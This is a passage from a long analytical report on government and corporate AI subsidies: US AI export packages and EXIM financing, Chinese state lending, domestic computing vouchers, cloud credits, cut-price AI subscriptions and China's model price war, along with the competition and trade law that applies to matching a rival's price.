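The agency presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware comes from the United States. If chips, servers and networking make up $60 million of a $100 million package, at least $30.6 million of that hardware value must be American. This can be difficult for AI packages because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has most of them made in Taiwan. Whether a package meets the threshold depends on how much of a chip's price counts as American inputs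 and services. A package that falls short can still qualify if the Commerce Secretary decides that it serves the national interest.

The rules on Chinese involvement are stricter. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in China or under majority Chinese control. A group can include a foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, if the model isn't Chinese and an American company deploys and supports it. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or models for a package sold in its own country, which may appeal to governments that want to build up a national AI company.

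Under these conditions, the programme can't match a Chinese offer in the strict sense. A ministry comparing an American package with Huawei's would be comparing different chips, software and security conditions as well as different loans. Even if the interest rates were identical, the better offer would depend on how the ministry valued the other differences.

The financial benefit of being chosen is also uncertain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) advertised easier access to federal financing tools. The formal notice promised less. It offered priority referrals to agencies that would still apply their own lending standards, and it did not guarantee a loan or an export licence. Applicants could say which kinds of help they most wanted, such as loans, guarantees, equity investments or political risk insurance.

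The agency received 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It had planned to check each one within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, or around 19 September for an application filed on the last day. The department named its first 33 groups on 16 November. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence".

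Nineteen companies lead the 33 groups, among them Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. Being chosen doesn't bring an export contract. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* described the purpose as getting foreign buyers to choose American AI over Chinese competitors such as Huawei, which had been expanding in Europe and Latin America. This broad claim about competition between companies doesn't establish whether Chinese state finance contributed to Huawei's sales.

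The programme fits traditional export credit only loosely, as one of its packages shows. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that Salesforce is offering customers AI agents that run on its own cloud. A foreign ministry could subscribe monthly without a loan. EXIM's help would matter more to a ministry that was buying servers or signing a multi-year contract.

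On 30 November the department opened a second round for groups formed around a single foreign deal. These groups can offer only the parts the buyer wants. This round is more likely to produce real matching because each application concerns an actual buyer, who may already have a Chinese offer.

### ExportAI and EXIM's room to lend

EXIM launched its ExportAI programme on 21 May 2026, while Commerce was still taking applications. EXIM (2026) said it would use the packages Commerce selects to spread American AI "before our competitors can gain ground". The bank is therefore acting before rivals make offers. Its aim would cover exporters who only fear that a customer will be offered a cheap Chinese loan, as well as those whose customers already have such an offer.

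In its launch announcement, EXIM promised potentially billions of dollars, new kinds of financing and simpler exporter statements in place of slow procedures. It gave no interest rate, repayment period, content threshold or list of eligible products. The clearest condition is the link to Commerce's packages, which indirectly brings in the 51% hardware test. EXIM also didn't say which exporter statements it meant. Simpler statements could help an American bidder reach a buyer in time, but they would make claims about matching rivals' subsidies harder to check if they replaced evidence about the competition.

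Around the time of ExportAI's launch, The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* reported that officials had not disclosed the interest rates, the length of the loans or the amount available for the first deals. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate ExportAI's subsidy value or compare it with that of a Chinese loan.

EXIM has plenty of unused capacity. The National reports that it approved $8.7 billion of transactions in the 2025 financial year and had $34.8 billion outstanding, about a quarter of its $135 billion ceiling. If it kept approving $8.7 billion a year and no borrower repaid anything, it would take more than 11 years to reach the ceiling. These figures are face values, and the subsidies within them are smaller. Even if every transaction carried the same 12.8% subsidy as the ministry's ten-year loan, the year's subsidy would be about $1.1 billion.

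In February 2026 Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed raising EXIM's lending ceiling to $205 billion. This would allow more lending but wouldn't supply any money, although Miningmx's *US lawmakers to push for $70bn critical minerals boost* called it $70 billion of additional funding. Cramer argued that EXIM reduces the trade deficit by helping foreigners buy American products. He said military sales, medicines, food, energy and critical minerals could benefit. Mining already accounts for about 40% of what EXIM has outstanding, and the bank has committed $10 billion to a national minerals stockpile. EXIM is far below its current ceiling, so AI exporters have more to gain from clear lending terms than from a higher ceiling.

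A more immediate problem is that EXIM's authority ends on 31 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. When Congress let it lapse for five months in 2015, EXIM could manage old loans but not approve new ones. After that, the bank had too few board members to approve any deal above $10 million until May 2019. According to a 2024 Stanford study cited by The National, the global sales of companies relying on EXIM fell by 18% between 2015 and 2019, mostly because they exported less.

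That finding is good evidence that export credit matters to the firms that use it, but it does not show whether foreign governments changed their own lending in response. The episode is still relevant to deterrence because, in the server model, a promise to match works only if the rival believes it. A foreign lender has less reason to believe a bank whose authority to lend may expire before the buyer signs.

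### The first deals

Neither Commerce nor EXIM had announced a loan for any of the 33 packages by early December 2026. The closest case is in El Salvador, where a Dell-led group formed only for that country offers servers built around Nvidia technology. E&N's *El Salvador* found no public record of a purchase contract or a working installation as of 19 November. The official catalogue did not specify the equipment, computing capacity or intended users.

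EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) have both held talks about financing a data centre in El Salvador that the state would own. The DFC can invest in projects abroad that involve no American exports. Congress raised its ceiling from $60 billion to $205 billion in December 2025, so it too has room to lend. Both agencies told reporters they had committed nothing, according to E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador*. Salvadoran officials hope to begin construction in the first half of 2027 if the financing comes through. E&N's accounts mention no competing Chinese offer.

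In July 2026 EXIM signed a framework agreement worth up to $15 billion with Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The fund owns Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, so the agreement could eventually finance AI hardware. The National reported no AI loan under it, and the "up to" figure in such agreements is the most a bank is willing to consider financing.

The agreement with Qatar is much more specific, but it permits exports instead of providing credit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department agreed on 23 November to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, a Qatari state-backed company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies will run in Qatar. The department valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars and mentioned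 no loan.

An export licence can be worth more to a rich buyer than a cheap loan, since a low interest rate doesn't help if the chips can't be shipped. The licence also costs the American taxpayer almost nothing and doesn't show up in any measure of subsidies. To match it, China would have to supply comparable chips, not just lend more. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's output has probably grown since then, and the chips differ in power, but the estimate suggests that China's early difficulty in exporting AI hardware was more a shortage of chips than of credit.

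American policy has also been inconsistent. In November 2026 Trump vowed to stop American companies from building data centres abroad. In early December, Knox (2026), in *Trump administration begins backtracking on no data centers abroad pledge*, reported that his administration was already moving to reverse that pledge. Buyers therefore can't be sure that an American offer will last, and neither can Chinese lenders deciding whether to improve their own offers.

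### What Chinese state banks have financed

China's export finance is very large, but its size depends on what one counts. Sinosure, the state insurer, covered more than $1 trillion of trade and investment in 2024. Most of this was short-term insurance against customers failing to pay, which may contain little or no subsidy. AidData counted $2.2 trillion of loans and grants from Chinese state institutions between 2000 and 2023, including commercial loans to companies in rich countries. According to Clarion, the Export-Import Bank of China alone had lent more than $149 billion for Belt and Road projects by 2019.

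Boston University's Global Development Policy Center uses a narrower definition, counting only loans from China's two main policy banks to foreign governments and state companies. It found that these loans fell from a peak of $87 billion in 2016 to less than $4 billion in 2021. This decline is a rough test of the idea that American matching restrains China. EXIM could not approve large loans from mid-2015 to May 2019, so if the threat of a match had been holding Chinese banks back, they should have lent more once the threat was gone. Their lending instead fell after 2016, as borrowers ran into trouble and Beijing tightened control over money leaving the country. Other things changed too, but EXIM's absence clearly did not cause a surge in this kind of lending.

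Chinese state finance for ordinary data centres abroad is well documented. In 2019 Kenya arranged about $170 million in Chinese finance for Huawei to build a data centre and related systems at Konza, a planned technology city. In 2021 Senegal opened a national data centre built with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment. A Chinese loan also supported Telecom Egypt's purchase of Huawei equipment in 2018. These cases show that Chinese lenders were willing to support digital infrastructure before the AI boom. Governments mostly wanted the data centres to store data and run public services, and the centres had no clusters of AI chips comparable to today's.

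There is far less evidence for AI-specific lending. Public information about Huawei's bid in Egypt covers the number of chips and the building schedule, but not the credit terms. American officials might reasonably assume that a Chinese state bank would finance the project, because those banks financed telecoms, but they would have no terms to copy.

In May 2025, an unconfirmed Chinese sale in Malaysia quickly became an argument for American action. A Malaysian deputy minister announced that a project there would use 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, presented the news as proof that China was now exporting complete AI systems. The minister's office soon withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had not sold the chips in Malaysia. Trump signed his order on AI exports two months after the announcement. The episode may have strengthened support for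 the order, but there was no Chinese loan for the United States to match, and there may have been no Chinese sale.

Government support for cloud services and AI models is even harder to trace, because a foreign customer of a subsidized Chinese cloud company would see only a lower price. Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek also let anyone download many of their models for free. A state bank has nothing to finance in a free download, although it could lend money for the servers on which a foreign government runs the model.

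China's public statements don't supply the missing information. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's order, Beijing published an action plan on global AI governance. The plan included help with computing infrastructure for developing countries, but it contained no loan terms that a buyer or rival lender could use. It was probably not a reply to the order, because governments take longer than three days to write such plans.

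Whether China or the United States moved first depends on the starting point. By the mid-2010s China already provided more medium- and long-term export credit than any other single country, which supports the American claim to be catching up. But if we count only programmes created specifically to export AI, the United States moved first. It had a named programme, a catalogue and a dedicated bank initiative before any comparable Chinese loan scheme was publicly known. Each government can therefore choose a starting point that makes its own spending look like a response to the other's.

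### Subsidised computing at home

Governments also pay for computing power that their own companies and researchers use. This support can affect exports indirectly, because a developer with cheap computing can offer a better or cheaper product abroad. The programmes below differ too much in form for their sums to be added together, and the sums date from different years.

| Programme | Announced sum | How it helps |
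|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen computing vouchers | Up to ¥500 million a year (December 2024) | Refunds up to half the cost of rented computing |
| Shanghai computing vouchers | ¥600 million (July 2025) | Reduces the cost of rented computing |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹103.7 billion over five years (March 2024) | Pays up to 40% of users' computing costs, among other aims |
| EU AI gigafactories | About €30 billion (November 2026) | Helps to build very large computing centres |
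| UK research computing | £1 billion (June 2025) | Expands public computers for researchers and start-ups |
| Japanese cloud subsidies | ¥72.5 billion for five firms (April 2024) | Pays part of the cost of AI computing equipment |
| South Korean chip purchases | ₩1.46 trillion (2025) | Buys about 13,000 advanced chips for national use |

The Chinese vouchers work like a partial refund. At the full rate, Shenzhen's yearly budget of about $70 million can support ¥1 billion of computing. The budget is small compared with the chip-factory programmes, but all of it is subsidy, and it equals the subsidy in about $550 million of export loans on the terms offered to the ministry.

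Shenzhen said in its December 2024 measures that the vouchers were meant to lower the cost of developing and training AI models. It did not present them as a response to a foreign subsidy. The city's closest rivals may be other Chinese cities, since Shanghai and Hangzhou have their own voucher schemes and want to attract the same companies. American states compete in a similar way by offering tax breaks. A count that treats China as one government would miss this competition.

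India's government instead selects private companies to supply chips at a low price, then pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 more than 38,000 chips were available through the scheme, and users paid an average of less than one US dollar an hour. When the Indian cabinet announced the AI mission that funds the scheme in March 2024, it cited wider access to computing and technological self-reliance as reasons. It set aside about 44% of the mission's budget for computing, with the rest going to data, skills, start-ups and Indian AI models.

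The European Commission emphasized international competition more. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 presented gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, as necessary for Europe to compete and keep its strategic autonomy. The Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for them that February. In November 2026, Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was planning seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion.

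The European fund came three weeks after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres. The timing makes it plausible that Europe was reacting to Stargate, but Stargate's backers described it as private investment, so Europe would have been responding to a rival's spending rather than to a subsidy. The European plan also involves less public money than its headline figure suggests. Under rules that the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would pay up to 17% of the investment in a gigafactory's computing equipment, and member states would pay at least as much. Even if the 17% applied to the whole €30 billion, the EU would pay only about €5.1 billion.

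Other governments had similar reasons for funding computing power. Japan designated cloud computing as critical to economic security in 2022 because it depended heavily on foreign providers, and its later grants went to Japanese cloud companies. A British government review in 2023 warned that the country had dropped to tenth in the world for large-scale computing capacity, and recommended buying thousands of AI chips for researchers. South Korea's government wanted domestic companies to have enough chips to build their own models.

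The United States has spent less on public computing of this kind. In January 2023, a government task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for a National AI Research Resource, mainly because university researchers couldn't afford the computers that large companies used. A pilot began a year later and depended partly on computing time donated by companies. The federal government didn't match China's vouchers with its own. American AI companies could raise enormous sums privately, which made a national scheme less urgent for them than for start-ups in Shenzhen or Bengaluru.

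In the Gulf, state-backed companies such as Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates buy or finance computing directly. Their budgets can't be compared with grants because a state fund may expect a profit. The subsidy is only the part of the fund's investment that a private investor would refuse to make on the same terms, and outsiders rarely have enough information to estimate it.

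Chengdu introduced computing vouchers in January 2023, the British review came out in March, and India, Japan and South Korea committed money over the next two years. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and advanced chips were scarce throughout 2023, so governments in every region faced the same demand at the same time. A twelve-month following rate would still count many of these programmes as responses to one another. The governments' documents mostly cite cost, shortage or dependence on foreign suppliers, although an official who feared a rival's subsidy could easily have described that fear as a concern about dependence.

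China offers a clearer case of one government responding to another, though it was responding to a restriction rather than a subsidy. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. Beijing had been discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips, and the lower bills compensated them for switching to Chinese ones, which use more power for the same work. American export controls had helped create the need for this subsidy, and an American subsidy of the same size would not have removed that need.

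### What a test of matching would need

To find out whether an American match changes Chinese terms, a researcher would need the Chinese offer before the match, the American offer, and any revised Chinese offer. The researcher would also need the interest rate, repayment period, currency, price and technical specification for each. The contest in Egypt is the only AI case so far that comes close to allowing this comparison, but neither side's credit terms are public.

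If Huawei cut its Egyptian bid by 10% after Washington became involved, the cut alone would not prove that the American offer had caused it. Huawei might have obtained cheaper chips, or Egypt might have asked for less equipment. Restraint by Chinese banks would be even harder to recognise, because a loan that a bank decided not to offer would leave no record.

Comparing countries would help if the American packages had gone to some buyers but not to other, similar ones. But many of the companies sell worldwide, so nearly every country could ask for a package from the catalogue. The effect of the package designed for El Salvador is easier to isolate, although that government was already moving closer to Washington on technology, and no Chinese bid is known there. If Chinese lenders stay away, it may be because they never expected to win.

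The round for single deals could produce better evidence if EXIM records the foreign offer behind each application and later publishes enough detail to compare the offers. EXIM normally publishes its yearly competitiveness report in the middle of the following year, so the report covering 2026 should come out in 2027, about when El Salvador hopes to start building its data centre. If EXIM finances that project, outsiders will have their first chance to work out from the loan how much subsidy an American AI export package contains.

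## Cloud credits and cut-price AI access offered by companies

In October 2024, a start-up building an AI product could get up to $350,000 of free computing from Google. Smaller cloud companies said they couldn't match such offers, much as exporters complain about rivals' cheap state loans. AI companies have since offered their products almost free to US federal agencies and to millions of people in India and China. They usually announce these prices, so it is easier to see who moved first than with export credit. It is harder to tell whether the companies that followed were matching a rival or had their own reasons to charge less.

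### How cloud credits work

A cloud credit is a sum that a customer can spend only with the cloud company that grants it, which deducts it from the customer's bills until it runs out or expires. Nearly every cloud company gives trial credits of up to about €1,000, usually valid for no more than three months, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 23-A-08 of 29 June 2023 on competition in the cloud sector* (2023). The larger companies also run support programmes for start-ups, whose credits can reach hundreds of thousands of euros and last for years.

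The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud infrastructure services provisional decision report* (2025) lists the largest credits available to start-ups in October 2024. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered up to $100,000, plus $300,000 for AI. Microsoft offered $150,000, and Google offered $200,000, or $350,000 to AI start-ups. OVHcloud, a much smaller French company, offered €100,000. Established companies can also get credits for moving their systems to the cloud, and AWS makes some of its credits conditional on large purchases.

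### When the credit runs out

A start-up often builds its product around its cloud company's own databases and tools. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that if the start-up later switches to another database service, it has to rewrite the code that uses the old one. Its staff must also learn new tools, and the old provider may charge an "egress fee" for transferring the start-up's data out.

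Suppose a large provider gives a start-up a $200,000 credit for two years, and the start-up uses all of it. From the third year, the start-up needs $300,000 of computing a year. A smaller provider charges 15% less, which would save $45,000 a year. But the move would occupy four engineers for three months, at $15,000 each a month, or $180,000 in total. Egress fees of 8 cents a gigabyte on 200 terabytes of data would add $16,000. The start-up would need more than four years to recover the combined cost of $196,000, so it stays with the large provider.

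It might have done better choosing the smaller provider at the start. With a $100,000 credit and the same 15% discount, it would have paid $835,000 over five years instead of $900,000. But $70,000 of that would have been due in the first two years, when it may have had no revenue.

The large provider can also profit. If computing costs it 40% of the list price, the credit costs $80,000 to supply, and a start-up that stays brings in $180,000 a year above cost. Even if only one start-up in three survives and stays, the provider recovers the cost of all three credits in about three years and four months. These figures are invented, but one large provider told the Autorité de la concurrence that its credits generally pay for themselves within three years. A small company with higher costs would spend more to supply the same credit and wait longer to recover the money.

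### What the French and British inquiries found

The French authority opened its cloud inquiry in January 2022 and questioned cloud companies, customers and trade associations. It found credits of up to $200,000 over two years. The large providers often offered similar amounts, which were up to ten times higher than what smaller companies offered.

A small provider told this inquiry that customers often asked it to match the market leaders, which it couldn't afford. A large provider defended its credits as comparable to its competitors'. That comparison shows that the large companies' offers had converged, but not that any of them had limited what it offered.

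The authority had no concern about trial credits and accepted that larger credits help start-ups. But it worried that the larger credits could tie the most promising young companies to a few providers, and that an equally efficient competitor might be unable to offer them profitably. It did not find that any company had broken the law. In a 2024 opinion on generative AI, the Autorité de la concurrence reported particularly high credits for AI start-ups and said that practices that lock in customers seemed to be intensifying.

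France also legislated on cloud credits. The government's 2023 bill proposed limiting credits to one year and banning any that required the customer to use only one provider, according to LexBlog. The law that passed in May 2024 limits credits to one year, including renewals, but needed a decree to set the details. The government planned to issue the decree in November 2024, but the Assemblée nationale still listed it as pending in May 2025. The one-year limit does not cap a credit's value, so a company could still give a start-up $200,000 to spend within the year.

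Britain's CMA was less worried about credits. Its *Cloud services market investigation summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that they were not harming competition "at present", but could do so if their value grew or their scope changed. The CMA's customer research found start-ups that used one company's credits and then moved to another's. One left IBM after six months because Google offered it $300,000 over two years to move everything. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had found that credits were worth 10 to 15 times less than the discounts customers get for committing to spend a certain amount.

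OVHcloud's *Response to the CMA Cloud Services market investigation’s provisional decision report* (2025) had objected to the same view in the provisional report, arguing that credits are small compared with other discounts but reach start-ups just as they choose a provider. It added that credits for AI start-ups had risen from between $150,000 and $200,000 to $350,000. The CMA later said that growth of this kind could cause harm, although its own list already included Google's $350,000 offer. The CMA also found that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year, so the start-ups that move from credit to credit are probably a small minority.

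Google has links to both sides of the British argument over cloud credits. It supports the Startup Coalition, which defended credits, and belongs to the Open Cloud Coalition, which called the largest providers' credits anti-competitive.

The two authorities disagreed less about the facts than about how to measure harm. The French authority asked how much credits affect promising young companies, while the British one compared credits with all the discounts in the market. Credits can be decisive for a start-up even if they are a small part of the market. Capacity Media's *AWS fires first shot* quotes Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, complaining that the CMA had "again ignored cloud credits", but the CMA had examined them and disagreed with him.

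The main British action in 2026 did not address cloud credits. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) announced on 31 March that AWS and Microsoft would drop egress fees for British customers who switch and make it easier to use several clouds together. These steps are voluntary, although the CMA's inquiry group had recommended considering binding powers (Kirkwood, *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*, 2026). In October the CMA said the two companies could do more (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

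Dropping the egress fee would help the start-up in the example only slightly. Moving would still take four years to pay for itself, because most of the cost is engineers' time. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce that work. If the agents halved it, the move would pay for itself in two years, which would reduce the lock-in from credits more than ending egress fees would.

France would prefer European rules on cloud credits. Its note in the OECD's *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services* (2025) suggested introducing them through the 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms.

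### The American study of AI partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied much larger deals. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two AI developers, which had to spend a large share of the money on their partners' cloud services.

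Such an investment works partly like a very large cloud credit, except that the cloud company also gets a share of the developer's profits or revenue. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for the developers to change provider and leave other developers short of computing power. They did not conclude that the deals were illegal, nor did they test whether Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic to match Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Two of the five commissioners disagreed with part of the report.

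### AI for $1 at US federal agencies

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for the US government, approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as AI suppliers on 5 August 2025. OpenAI announced its offer the next day.

| Announced in 2025 | Company and product | Price per agency | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
| 12 August | Anthropic, Claude | $1 | One year |
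| 21 August | Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Until the end of 2026 |
| 2 September | Microsoft, Copilot | Free with its most expensive office licence | Up to one year |
| 25 September | xAI, Grok | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 |

Anthropic matched OpenAI's price within a week and made the offer to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Google and xAI then undercut it, and Perplexity, an AI search company, later offered 18 months of access for 25 cents. The price differences are symbolic, since the gap between $1 and 42 cents comes to $232 across 400 agencies. The length of the offers, which rose from one year to 18 months, matters more.

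The repeated small price cuts suggest that the companies were watching each other. But the GSA had been seeking discounts for the whole government since April and was negotiating with all of them. Each company also had a reason to get officials used to its product before they had to pay for it. These factors explain the low prices better than matching rivals does, because a company hoping for years of government business might charge $1 even if no rival had.

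OpenAI's one-year price was due to end in August 2026. Anthropic's offer ended early, in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products after a dispute with the Pentagon that was unrelated to price. He gave the Pentagon, which had a separate contract, six months to phase them out, which suggests how long it can take to replace an AI system. The prices agencies pay after the introductory year will be a better guide than the introductory prices to whether competition has lowered the cost of AI for the government.

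### Free subscriptions in India

In India, AI companies made similar offers to the public, often through phone companies. On 15 July 2025, Google offered students a free year of its AI Pro subscription. Two days later, the phone company Airtel began giving its roughly 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which had a list price of ₹17,000.

In August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription at ₹399 a month. On 28 October it announced a free year, a saving of ₹4,788, for Indian users who signed up during a promotion starting on 4 November. On 30 October Google and Jio, Airtel's competitor, announced 18 free months of AI Pro, worth ₹35,100 at list price. They first offered it to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans, and soon to everyone on those plans.

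The offers all ended up free, but differed in length and what they included. Google's was worth about seven times as much as OpenAI's at list prices, though people who would never have paid for a subscription may value both much less.

Google and Jio could hardly have negotiated their partnership in the two days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI needed no partner for its offer, so it could have rushed it out after hearing of Google's plans, but the dates alone don't show that it did.

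A better explanation for these offers is that the companies were trying to enter a new market. Perplexity had done the same in 2024, when it gave free one-year subscriptions to customers of SoftBank in Japan and SK Telecom in South Korea. India has hundreds of millions of internet users, but few pay for software, so a company that gives away subscriptions there loses little revenue.

Airtel stopped accepting new claims in January 2026, and its customers' free years end between July 2026 and January 2027. The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended in November 2026, and Jio's first customers have free access until about the end of April 2027. Someone who signed up at the right times could therefore move from one free service to another, like the start-ups in the British research.

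### China's price war

Chinese companies have matched each other's prices more clearly. They charge software developers by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The table gives prices per million tokens that a developer sends to the model. The companies announced no end date for any of the price cuts.

| Date in May 2024 | Company | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek | ¥1 for its new V2 model |
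| 11 | Zhipu | ¥1 for a basic model, down from ¥5 |
| 15 | ByteDance | ¥0.8 for its main Doubao model |
| 21 | Alibaba | ¥0.5 for Qwen-Long, down from ¥20 |
| 21 | Baidu | Two smaller models free |
| 22 | Tencent | A smaller model free |

DeepSeek had lower costs because its V2 model used only a small part of its network for each token and needed much less memory for long texts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the price was slightly above cost and that he hadn't expected to start a price war.

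Costs were falling throughout the industry, but Alibaba's probably didn't fall by 97% in the two weeks after DeepSeek's launch. Baidu made some of its models free within hours of Alibaba's price cut. Price matching explains this timing better than falling costs do, although the companies weren't selling identical products. Baidu, for example, kept charging for its best model.

The closest match came that December. On the 18th, ByteDance priced a model that interprets images at ¥3 per million tokens. On the 31st, Alibaba cut the price of its main competing model by 85%, to the same ¥3.

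Competition had pushed prices down quickly, but some later rose when computing power was scarce. DeepSeek launched its V3 model in December 2024 with an introductory price that expired on 8 February 2025. Its price for generated text then rose from ¥2 to ¥8 per million tokens. In February 2026 Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% as demand grew.

The largest companies were meanwhile paying people to use their chatbots. For the Lunar New Year in 2026, Tencent promised ¥1 billion in cash gifts and Baidu ¥500 million. About a week later, Alibaba announced a ¥3 billion campaign, which included free drinks ordered through its Qwen app. Alibaba may have been trying to outbid Tencent, but it needed users anyway because it had launched the app only in November. The campaigns were tied to the holiday and ended soon after.

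None of these companies made a standing promise to match its competitors' prices, so a company that cut its price could hope to win customers before its rivals cut theirs.

### Meeting a competitor's price in competition law

In the United States, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 restricts sellers from charging different buyers different prices for the same goods if this could harm competition. Its "meeting competition" defence lets a seller offer a lower price in good faith to match a competitor's, but not to beat it.

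The Supreme Court ruled in *Standard Oil v. FTC* in 1951 that matching a competitor's lower price in good faith is a complete defence to a charge of price discrimination, even if the lower price harms competition. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* in 1978, it held that a seller needs a good-faith belief in the competing offer, not certainty. The court also warned that competitors who check prices with each other may be breaking price-fixing law. The OECD Arrangement, by contrast, expects government lenders to ask each other about their offers.

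The Act covers only goods for use or resale in the United States. A company that cuts the price of servers for an American buyer may need the defence, but one selling servers for use in Egypt would not. Courts have also refused to apply the Act to services, which probably include cloud computing and AI subscriptions.

A company that sells AI services very cheaply in the United States could still face a claim that it was trying to create a monopoly. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Brooke Group*, the accuser has had to show that the price was below cost and that the company could expect to recover its losses later by charging more. A price of $1 for a year of AI may well be below cost, but it is hard to prove that the company could expect to recover its losses while several companies make similar offers.

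European Union law is stricter with dominant companies. In *AKZO* (1991), the EU's highest court held that a dominant company normally abuses its position if it charges less than its average variable cost, meaning the average cost per unit of the expenses that rise with output. Wanadoo, a French internet provider, argued that it had sold broadband at a loss to match its competitors. An EU court ruled in 2007 that a dominant company has no absolute right to do so. The highest court upheld that decision in 2009 and held that the European Commission didn't have to prove that Wanadoo could recover its losses.

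A dominant cloud company therefore couldn't justify its own credits by pointing to its competitors'. The Autorité de la concurrence noted that free credits could be an extreme form of loyalty discount, or even predatory pricing, where rivals can't realistically compete for part of a customer's business. A court's finding might depend on the period it examined, because in the start-up example the provider spends $80,000 in the first two years and then earns $180,000 a year if the start-up stays.

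### When a discount involves public money

A company's own discount, however large, is not a subsidy under WTO rules, because the money doesn't come from a government or public body. Alibaba's shareholders bear the cost of its giveaways and may object if the new users never bring in revenue. A government that spent public money to match a purely private discount would be the first to subsidise.

A discount can become a subsidy if a government reimburses the company or directs it to charge less. A discount from a state-owned company can also count as government support, but the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2011 that state ownership alone isn't enough and that the company must have or exercise government authority.

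One bill can include both a discount and a subsidy. Suppose a cloud company cuts a customer's bill from ¥100,000 to ¥80,000, and a city then refunds half of the reduced bill, as Shenzhen's computing vouchers can. The customer pays ¥40,000 after a private discount of ¥20,000 from the company and a public subsidy of ¥40,000 from the city. If the company had raised its list price because it expected the refund, some of the city's money would end up with the company.

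With their $1 offers to American agencies, companies subsidize the government. If the agencies later renewed at more than the market price, perhaps because the software had become too difficult to replace, they could end up subsidizing the companies.

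## How analysts judge claims that AI subsidies must be matched

Unlike a company that sells its AI for $1, a government that matches a foreign loan risks public money. American analysts argued about that risk in 2026 while Congress considered whether to renew EXIM's lending authority. Most of them wrote to influence the decision, and several work for organisations with a settled view of subsidies. Academic economists have better evidence because they can study what happened when a political dispute stopped most of EXIM's lending between 2015 and 2019.

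### Matching before buyers commit themselves

Advocates of matching quickly argue that switching suppliers is expensive once a buyer has chosen one. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* (2026) predicts that the country whose technology has the most developers and users will win the AI race. The institute, which former Trump officials founded, supports the administration's export programme and wants EXIM and the DFC to reserve up to a quarter of their available limits, or about $75 billion, for AI.

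American Affairs' *Revitalizing the Export-Import Bank for Great Power Competition* (2026) says that China will subsidise regardless of what the United States does. It cites a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for making international production chains more dependent on China. It also notes that a country choosing a telecoms supplier adopts that supplier's security design and trains its staff on the equipment, so a better American product may arrive too late. The article calls for EXIM to have a lending ceiling of at least $300 billion and the freedom to ignore the OECD Arrangement in strategic deals. It carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government, which suggests that the author works for the government.

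Lock-in can justify a match even when the first sale earns little. Suppose an exporter has a 50% chance of winning the ministry's data centre contract, and a rival's cheap loan cuts this to 20%. Matching the loan restores the 50% chance and costs $12.8 million if the exporter wins. The match pays if the contract and the later sales it brings are worth more than about $21 million to the exporter's country. If the rival's loan had cut the chance only to 45%, the contract and later sales would have to be worth more than $128 million. The case for matching therefore depends on how much the rival's loan influences the buyer's choice, as well as on how long the buyer stays with its supplier.

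The institute's examples of lock-in mostly have nothing to do with government loans. Nvidia protected its lead with CUDA, the software that AI developers prefer for its chips. Transsion, the largest smartphone company in Africa, put Chinese AI models on its phones in 2025, so more than 40% of the continent's smartphone users now get one by default. American Affairs gives a closer example, solar panels. Chinese-owned firms made less than 2% of the world's solar cells in 2004 and more than 80% in 2024, after China had put over $50 billion of subsidies into the supply chain. But an American export loan would not have matched subsidies that made the panels themselves cheaper.

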